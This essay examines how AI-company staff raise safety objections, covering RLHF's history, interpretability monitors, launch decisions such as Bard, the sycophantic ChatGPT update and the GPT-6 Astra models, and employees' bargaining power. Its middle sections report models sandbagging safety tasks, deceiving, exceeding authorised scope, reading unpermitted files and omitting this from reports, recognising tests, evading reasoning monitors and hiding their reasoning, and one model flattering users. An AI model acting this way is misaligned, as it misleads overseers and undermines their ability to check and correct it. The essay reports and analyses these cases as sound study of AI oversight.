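Some concerns are too large for technical work. An engineer can fix a bug, but good engineering won't reverse a decision to sell the product to an army. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software. These ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, partly because of the company's incentives and partly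 because their own position was precarious.

Conditions have since improved in some companies. Deng and colleagues' review includes a recent study that found fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where their employer supported it. Some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation of a model's continuing evaluation, so they no longer have to take time from their other work to do it.

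More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked the expertise to do it well. In one study, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, although a model can often infer sex from the other columns. In another, they ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. An engineer with good intentions and the freedom to act on them can therefore leave a problem in place while convincing others that it is fixed.

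Deng and colleagues point out that frontier AI companies still need study. It is hard to predict how far these findings apply to them. A frontier company employs many more safety specialists than a typical firm, which could give a worried engineer better support or leave the engineer with less to decide.

### Human feedback, from a backflip to ChatGPT

A technical method can spread much further than a threshold set by one team. The best-known example began as safety research in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. The paper addressed goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula. If engineers train a system on a bad formula, it may learn to get a high score without doing what they wanted.

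In their method, a person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A reward model learned to score clips so that the gap between two scores predicted the choice. If clip A scores *a* and clip B scores *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73%. The robot practised whatever earned high scores, people compared clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeated. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

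OpenAI researchers soon applied the idea to text, and found that one line of code could greatly affect what a model learned. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Graders had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write almost nothing else.

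The method reached customers with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained the model on both. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models also made things up less often and produced less toxic text when told to be respectful, though they showed no significant improvement on bias. OpenAI made them the default for its business customers in January 2022. ChatGPT, released that November, used nearly the same training method.

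On one reading, safety research made the world's most popular chatbot better behaved. A model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, or continue an insult with more insults. Human feedback gave developers a practical way to train models to help people and refuse dangerous requests, and companies adopted it without being forced to by law or protest.

The less favorable reading is that it turned an awkward research tool into a product anyone could use, which brought in customers and investors and intensified the race to build more powerful models. The same evidence supports both readings. Graders may prefer an answer because it is safer, more useful, or more flattering to them, and a company can sell answers with any of these qualities.

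Christiano defended the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that it had done little to speed up AI, because imitating good examples works nearly as well and other people would have developed the method anyway as it became more valuable. Both points are plausible, but if others would soon have developed it, its inventors also deserve less credit for the good it did. A defender has to explain why getting the method early helped safety more than it helped sales. Christiano answers that researchers needed a working version before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work people can't judge.

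The inventors were also specialists with time to choose their own problem, rather than ordinary engineers. One of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Applied practitioners mattered more once a company had to recruit graders, write their instructions and make the training reliable. Their work affected what millions of people saw, but by then the company had already decided to use the method.

### Monitors that look inside the model

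More recently, safety researchers at Anthropic have brought interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, into everyday use. A model produces long lists of numbers called activations as it works, which contain information about what it is doing but which people can't read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both copies receive a greater reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Leaving something important out of the description usually makes the activation harder to rebuild.

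Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so, which can make a test result misleading. The training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December 2026, Anthropic was basing some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team had also shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already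 announced a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls a "strategic pivot" away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Lindsey attributes the change at Anthropic to a practical need for another kind of monitor. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers had another kind of monitor ready to try.

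Self-assessment probably spread for similar reasons. Researchers had already published the idea that a language model could monitor its own behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues made it cheap to run. The model has already processed the conversation and kept the results in memory, so an assessment takes only a short instruction and a few words of output. Self-assessment has since revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A company is much more likely to adopt a safety method that costs almost nothing to run than one that doubles its computing bill, and much of applied engineers' work is making methods cheaper.

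These monitors are good evidence that technical work can change how a company operates. They are weaker evidence about applied practitioners, because this research is the interpretability team's job. But a monitor in production also needs someone to make it fast, route its alerts to the right people and choose a threshold, which involves the same trade-off Dana faced.

### Whether small choices add up

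Software can repeat a good choice millions of times, but the engineer who made that choice may be responsible for only part of the effect. Dana's improved filter stops 100 more harmful requests a day, or 36,500 a year. If a colleague would have made the same improvement three months later, her counterfactual effect, the difference she made compared with what would have happened anyway, is only about 9,100 requests. If half of those users rephrase their request and get through, it falls to about 4,550. That is an eighth of the yearly total, but still a good result for a few weeks' work.

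Other people's choices also matter, and they may have the opposite effect. With the original filter, a manager could take a few seconds to raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 to reduce complaints. That would let through another 180 harmful requests a day, more than Dana's improvement stopped. Small choices add up reliably only when they have similar effects and nobody with more authority reverses them.

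Companies often use product metrics to decide which technical choices to keep. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023). These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics that determined rewards. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. A company might disband a team after an engineer has spent a year persuading it to take a test seriously.

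Deadlines weaken testing in a way that is harder to notice, because the tests still take place. In studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed from 2024 and 2025, practitioners who were short of time did only superficial checks for bias, although they knew how to do deeper ones. Several other studies found that leaders pushed back when responsible-AI work cost money or delayed a launch. Engineers had more success when customers wanted the same thing. For example, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

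Sometimes the engineers' authority is limited from the start. An early study in the same review found that companies had told some staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than actively look for harmful bias. Someone with those instructions can do excellent technical work without ever examining the problem that worries them most.

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how a reasonable technical choice can go wrong even when the metrics favour it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept the model from flattering people. Some expert testers felt the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests and users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched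 it. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the launch.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured flattery. An engineer could have written a rough flattery test beforehand without asking anyone, but only someone with authority over the launch could have delayed it because of a bad score.

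## Raising a safety objection before a launch

Some expert testers felt that the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 was slightly off, but they had no score to support this. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and in a post-mortem the following month it called this the wrong decision.

Some of the testers were worried about the model's tone and style, but none had complained about flattery, so a manager who took them seriously would still have had to work out what was wrong.

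OpenAI changed its launch rules only after this public embarrassment. It promised to treat problems such as deception, invented facts and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the trial results looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery and give more weight to hands-on testing, the kind of evidence its testers had offered.

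### The reviewers who opposed Bard

Google's reviewers had a stronger case two years earlier, but they didn't stop the launch either. In March 2023, two employees whose job was to review Google's AI products recommended against the imminent release of Bard, the company's rival to ChatGPT, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the review told the New York Times that the director of the reviewers' group removed the recommendation and played down the risks (Grant and Weise, *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, 2023). The director said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to the review. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, it wasn't the reviewers' job to say whether it should go ahead.

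Other staff also objected. Alba and Love of Bloomberg reported in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that when one employee asked Bard how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash. In an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed, another employee asked colleagues not to launch Bard. Google released it on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

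Google told the Times that it had limited the launch because of these debates, so the reviewers may have had some effect. They had an official role and concrete examples of dangerous answers, but if the director's account of the rules is right, nothing they found could have counted as a vote against the launch.

### How a test result delayed GPT-6 Astra

By August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical, a level of dangerous hacking ability that the company had defined in writing. It had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It had also begun to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, and said that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model.

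OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes how the company then gathered firmer evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and discovered two previously unknown flaws in the process.

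Human experts also led tests against well-defended software. Astra wrote an attack that, when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had definitely reached the Critical level.

OpenAI paused a lot of work that summer, only some of it because of the Astra result. In response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI didn't know about for a week according to Fortune (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The Astra result led to stricter security requirements and extra monitoring for that model. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, and said the new security standards had caused great cost and delay.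 The company restarted its large training run on 28 August.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September under the name GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after the first warning. The rating mostly affected the terms of the launch. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more often. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

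The evaluators had reported a result through the normal channel, and there is no sign that management resisted it. The case is good evidence that a test result can delay a model, but it provides little evidence about what happens when executives disagree.

Another worry about the same model did not stop its release. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a launch, OpenAI wrote that if Astra secretly did badly on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer, a news site that covers AI, quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it didn't like. OpenAI answered that its main protection was the model's underlying alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer. A request to delay the launch over this worry would be hard to support, since the fear is that the model would make the evidence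 look fine. Williams's comment doesn't show that anyone made such a request.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and people expected it to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the company was launching models "at breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra early in September and two smaller GPT-6 models later that month.

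On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release. The company confirmed it the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

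Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that in OpenAI's own tests the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope and at accurately reporting the actions it had taken. A model that reads files it had no permission to open and then leaves this out of its report is much harder to supervise than one that is sometimes slow or wrong.

OpenAI probably found these results hard to ignore for two reasons. It had written in *Path to Astra* that a model with such hacking skills could cause harm even if no user wanted it to, and that it held these models to a very high standard of alignment. It had also just advertised GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that, in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when production safeguards were off, while GPT-6 Astra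 never did. A successor that strayed more often would have been awkward to sell a month later. OpenAI could have used other tests as well, so the zero may not be the exact figure that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to match.

OpenAI was under pressure to launch, since it confirmed the cancellation one day before DevDay, its developer conference. But cancelling was also less of a loss than it might seem, because OpenAI still had a new model to present there, GPT-6.1 Sol, and customers who wanted the most powerful version could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

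The public accounts show that poor results on alignment tests were enough for OpenAI to give up a planned release of a flagship model, which is a good deal more than the testers of 2025 achieved. They don't describe researchers overcoming an executive who wanted to launch. Jain held a senior safety post, and the tests were part of the company's regular work. After the flattering update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. That promise may have helped, in which case the earlier testers had some influence on the decision, though they never saw the model.

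OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The company said the model outperformed GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). The model also reached the Critical level for hacking ability, and OpenAI's tighter safeguards blocked some legitimate security research along with the dangerous kind.

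OpenAI reported in its system card that the new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That is close to one of the two faults that had sunk GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, argued that OpenAI is losing ground because the model is better at recognising tests but its scores are only similar.

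OpenAI may have fixed the serious problem and accepted a milder version of the other one, which would be a reasonable decision. It may also have grown more tolerant after seven weeks without the product. Distinguishing these explanations would require both models' scores on the same tests.

### The debate over unreleased models

Mills reported that by late November 2026, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills's sources said these models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some got better at cheating when training rewarded them for passing tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it.

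Some of the employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profit ahead of safety.

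An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is a fair point, and it supports employees who want to stop training more than those who would settle for internal use.

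Six days after the story appeared, Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause on general releases of new advanced models. The timing is weak evidence that the worried employees caused the pause. Anthropic's leaders had been calling publicly for slower development since September, and a decision like this may take longer than six days. The employees also wanted different things, so almost any cautious step would have matched what some of them had asked for.

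### Why some objections succeeded

| Case | Who raised the problem | Evidence | Standard | Pressure to launch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Two product reviewers and other staff | Examples of dangerous answers | A review with no power to block | ChatGPT's success | Limited launch |
| ChatGPT update, 2025 | Expert testers | A sense that something was off | None that covered the fault | Good scores and satisfied trial users | Launch, then withdrawal |
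| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Evaluation staff and outside or in-house experts | Working attacks on hardened systems | The Critical threshold | A planned flagship release | Delay, then a restricted launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Internal testers and the head of safety systems | Worse results than its predecessor in two evaluations | The company's bar for alignment | An October date and a developer conference | Cancellation |
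| Unreleased models, 2026 | Many employees, mostly unnamed | Experience with the models and internal tests | No agreed one | Competition and profit | Unsettled |

In these cases, objections based on measured results fared better than those based on general unease, particularly when the company already had a standard to compare the results with. If a threshold is set in advance, the objector doesn't have to win an argument about how much danger is acceptable while a launch date approaches. The pattern is plausible, but the sample is tiny, and companies are more willing to disclose that they held a model back for safety than that they launched one over their testers' objections.

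The objector's job only partly explains the pattern. Google's reviewers had an official role, and their director overruled them. But the people behind both delays in 2026 were employed to find such problems, and one of them ran the company's safety systems. There is no recorded case of an ordinary applied engineer stopping a launch. An engineer who finds a similar problem will usually need a safety team to take it up.

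The climate of 2026 explains more. OpenAI's models had broken into another company in July, and a repeat would have been disastrous. TechSpot noted that little more than a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they didn't slow down. A year earlier, the results that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra might well have led only to a warning label.

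But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same climate, despite admitting that it would probably fail to detect deliberate underperformance. If fear of another incident were enough to hold back a model, this admission should have caused a longer delay. OpenAI had no score for the problem and no threshold that the model had failed to meet. The most likely explanation for the outcomes in 2026 is that the break-in made management willing to accept delays, and management decided which models to delay based on measured results.

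This is uncomfortable for the employees who spoke to Mills, because they worry most about models that recognise tests and disguise their reasoning. These abilities make measurements less trustworthy, so a company that acts only on measured results may become more confident as a model gets better at hiding its faults. In 2025 OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, which addresses this problem in principle. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep that promise, because the evidence against the model included poor scores.

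### Preparing an objection

Dana, the hypothetical engineer with the homework chatbot, had a better objection than the ChatGPT testers because she had compared the new model with the old one. She found six dangerous answers from the new model in 200 conversations and none from the old one.

A sceptical manager may say that the six failures could be bad luck. If the two models were equally likely to fail, the chance that all six failures would come from the new one is about 1.5%, so luck is a poor explanation. If the test had covered only 50 conversations per model and found two failures, both from the new one, the chance would be about 25%, and luck would be a plausible explanation. Dana should also avoid claiming that the old model is safe, because a model that fails 1.5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 conversations without a failure.

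The next step is to look for an innocent explanation before somebody else suggests one, as OpenAI did when it suspected that Astra had seen the ExploitBench answers. Dana could check that both models had the same settings and ask a colleague to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. She also needs to explain how she chose the conversations. If she made them unusually difficult, they can show that the new model is worse, but not how often it will fail with real teenagers.

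A percentage means more to a manager when expressed as a number of people. Suppose 2,000 of the chatbot's daily conversations concern distress and resemble Dana's tests. A failure rate of 3% would then produce 60 dangerous answers a day, or 2,520 over the six weeks she wants for retraining. A filter that catches three quarters of them would leave 15 a day. These figures show the manager what each option would achieve and make it harder to treat the filter as a complete solution.

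Dana should then find out which rule applies. A company's safety framework probably won't cover a homework chatbot, but the product may have its own launch criteria or a policy on self-harm. If there is a written limit, she can send a short message giving the limit, the result, and the difference between them. If there isn't one, she can reasonably compare the new model with the one customers already use. A new version that is more dangerous than the old one is hard to defend, which is probably partly why the two results for GPT-6.1 Astra had so much influence.

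Her request should be specific and include a fallback. She could ask first for the six-week delay and, if the manager refuses, for a filter, a launch to adults only, and an agreed failure rate at which the company would withdraw the new version. Managers find it easier to concede when they have something else to launch, as OpenAI did at DevDay. However, the manager may accept the fallback immediately and never consider the delay. If Dana thinks the filter would be inadequate, she should say so in the same message.

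Dana should write to the person who can change the launch date as soon as she has a result she trusts, because a delay becomes more expensive once the company has bought advertising, signed customer contracts or made public announcements. She could also ask a safety researcher to repeat the test, which would give her a second result and an ally whose job is safety.

Employees who may discuss evidence with colleagues aren't necessarily allowed to share it outside the company. OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Whoever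 is right, an employee who works with outside testers would be wise to get written confirmation of what they may share.

### Signs that the review is a formality

A safety review can't affect a launch if no result would delay it. An engineer can find out whether any would by asking, before the tests begin, what score would delay the launch. If nobody knows, or if the team chooses the pass mark after seeing the results, the review probably serves to document a decision that someone has already made.

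In Bard's case, if the Times's sources are right, someone removed the reviewers' recommendation from their own report. Managers sometimes need to correct reviewers' mistakes, but they can attach the original report so that the people who decide can read both versions. Anthropic's rule that internal feedback goes to the board with the Risk Report provides some protection against such removals.

A thorough review can also check for the wrong things, as OpenAI's did with the flattering ChatGPT update. People who use the model all day may notice a fault before anyone has written a test for it, so their warnings are useful. A team that records these warnings and then builds the missing test is taking its review seriously, even if it misses the first fault.

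Companies sometimes admit the same weakness in one launch document after another. OpenAI wrote in September that it would probably fail to catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming on purpose, and reported eleven weeks later that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading some monitoring. Publishing this is much better than hiding it, and OpenAI did add safeguards. But if no one can say how much worse the problem would have to get to stop a launch, the admission has become routine paperwork.

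A lack of objections isn't reassuring either if people are afraid to object. The three researchers OpenAI fired said the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with speaking out. Apart from the timing, no public evidence connects the firings to GPT-6.1 Astra. But if employees believed that objecting was dangerous, even mistakenly, fewer warnings would reach managers.

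Some safety reviews work well without ever blocking a launch, because teams fix faults when they know someone will test for them. An employee can check whether a review has this effect by comparing the first test results with the product customers received. If the last five reviews found serious problems and none of the products changed, the next objection probably needs to go to someone above the reviewers.

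## How much bargaining power machine-learning staff have

When the evidence doesn't persuade a manager, an employee may still get their way if ignoring them would hurt the company. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, thought AI staff had plenty of bargaining power because companies wanted to hire more of them than existed. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, had said much the same: "There aren't enough researchers to go around."

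### The cost of losing someone

A company that considers only its own costs should grant an employee's request when

*p* × (*R* + *D* + *K*) > *C*

Here *p* is how much more likely the employee is to leave if the company refuses their request. *R* is the cost of replacing them, *D* the cost of the delay to their work, and *K* the damage if they take their knowledge to a rival. *C* is the cost of granting the request.

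Suppose Dana, the invented applied engineer, has a colleague, Ravi, who leads work on a new training method. The figures are also invented.

| | Ravi, senior researcher | Dana, applied engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement (*R*) | $30 million | $150,000 |
| Delay (*D*) | $90 million | $200,000 |
| Knowledge (*K*) | $80 million | $50,000 |
| Total cost of losing them | $200 million | $400,000 |
| Extra chance of leaving (*p*) | 25% | 25% |
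| Expected cost of refusing | $50 million | $100,000 |

Suppose Dana and Ravi each ask for two more weeks of safety tests before a launch, which would cost the company $20 million. The company should agree if Ravi asks but refuse if Dana does, because the expected cost of refusing her is only 1/200 of the cost of the delay. If Ravi asks the company to cancel a model worth $2 billion, it will refuse even if it is certain he will resign. Dana can still win smaller requests, such as a filter that takes $60,000 of other engineers' time, because agreeing costs the company less than risking her departure.

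Companies sometimes have reason to hold out even when the sum favours conceding, because giving in to one researcher encourages others to make demands, which adds to *C*. The company may also have a cheaper way to keep the researcher, usually by offering money. If a $10 million bonus would satisfy Ravi, the company need not spend $20 million on a delay. A researcher who would turn the bonus down is therefore more likely to win a safety concession than an equally scarce colleague who would take it.

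The threat to leave also has to be believable, which depends on the employee's other options. In November 2023, Microsoft promised a job to anyone who left OpenAI, and the threat of a mass departure ended the board's attempt to remove the chief executive, according to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023).

### How scarce the staff are

Ravi's numbers are plausible for the top of the market. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of the team from the start-up Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT, left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two days after his move was announced, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

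According to Axios, such people are valuable for their technical knowledge, but also because they know which ideas are worth pursuing, have run enormous experiments, and attract other scientists who want to work with them. Two of Jumper's colleagues followed him to Anthropic soon after he left. In the inequality, *K* is large for a departure like his, even if he never tells his new employer a secret.

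Companies do worry about secrets, though. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple is suing, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

Two sets of figures cover a much larger group. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), from the venture capital firm SignalFire, measured how many employees stayed for two years. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by the company Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, excluding managers and executives.

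| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who stayed two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Technical hires for each departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 3 in 2025 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | Not given |

Anthropic's 22 hires per departure partly reflect its growth. A company that starts the year with 100 people, loses 10 and ends with 200 has made 110 hires, or 11 for each departure. If it ends with 110 instead, it has made only 20 hires, or 2 for each departure.

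Staff often move between these companies, but more in some directions than others. According to SignalFire figures in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire expected some of this because Anthropic was new and fashionable, while DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff. In Zeki's more recent data, 25% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some others started companies, including David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems and raised $1.1 billion in his start-up's first funding round.

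This makes a threat to leave easy to believe if it comes from Ravi. Dana's position is less clear. A company that doubles its technical staff every year clearly wants people like her, but it has also shown that it can find them. Fortune (2026) reported base salaries of $400,000 and more at Anthropic, a tiny fraction of what delaying a flagship model would cost.

Leaving in large numbers doesn't guarantee a concession either. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a tougher review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, to keep useful results from competitors. Zeki's researchers think this weakened one of the lab's main attractions, and one former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab were "suddenly" building products for Google. The departures hurt Google, but Nolan doesn't report that they won anyone more freedom to publish. Perhaps Google thought that openness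 would do it more harm than losing the researchers.

### What the researchers got

Curi wrote in Axios on 2 October 2026 that elite researchers have influence because they are in short supply. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. Its president had dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised.

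Some people in Washington also thought the researchers were powerful, and didn't like it. A source close to the administration said the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Curi reported that researchers had also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

But her sources pointed out that executives were also responding to the political backlash and to safety incidents. Some regulation now looked inevitable, so companies concentrated on shaping the rules in their favour.

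The two explanations may both be right, because they concern opposite sides of the inequality. A company has more to lose by refusing when researchers are scarce, and political pressure leaves it with less to lose by conceding, since supporting a bill that may pass anyway doesn't give up much. A modest amount of bargaining power might then be enough. This doesn't show that the same researchers could win something their employer badly wanted to avoid, such as a year without a new model. A concession that the company made when politicians and the public weren't asking for it would be a better test of the researchers' power.

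### What weakens staff

AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them gradually and normally lose the rest if they leave. If Dana has $900,000 in shares that will vest over the next three years, resigning could cost her more than two years' salary. A rival may make up the loss, but it will do so more readily for an elite researcher than for Dana. Elite researchers also negotiate favourable vesting schedules, according to Curi, so the people with the most bargaining power can also best afford to use it.

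Anthropic's shares started trading on 18 November 2026. Staff at a newly listed company often face a lockup, a period in which insiders can't sell. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lockups than usual and letting shareholders sell some shares in the offering itself. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) noted that insiders still had billions of shares locked up after the listing. Employees don't usually forfeit vested shares by resigning, but publicly criticising the company during a lockup may reduce the value of shares they can't yet sell.

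The fall in AI shares that autumn has mixed effects on staff's bargaining power. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, they opened at $111.50, and two days later they closed at $88.30. If Dana had 10,000 unvested shares, their value would have fallen from $1,115,000 to $883,000, so Dana would have given up $232,000 less by leaving. But a fall across the industry also makes rivals' share offers less attractive and gives companies a reason to hire fewer people. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, had dropped sharply within six months of listing, and that employees who had held on to them lost money. Someone who has just lost a large part of their savings is less likely to risk their job.

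Owning shares doesn't give staff much control, either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The company planned a class of shares for employees other than the founders, with votes "only on certain limited matters". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the board. Employees therefore have a say when the founders and the Trust disagree, but they can't outvote the founders.

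Visa rules weaken the bargaining power of many staff who are not American. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses or leaves a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. A famous researcher can find a new sponsor within days, but an ordinary engineer with children at school may decide not to risk leaving.

Secrecy between teams reduces several terms in the inequality. An engineer who knows only one part of a system has less to offer a rival and is easier to replace. They may also not know that another team shares their worry, or that there is anything to worry about. In July 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who receive its complete Risk Reports. It had a reasonable security motive, but the change left fewer people who could object based on the full evidence. Noncompete clauses, which temporarily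 stop people from working for a rival, also weaken bargaining power. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict ones to keep elite researchers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce these clauses, so they matter more elsewhere.

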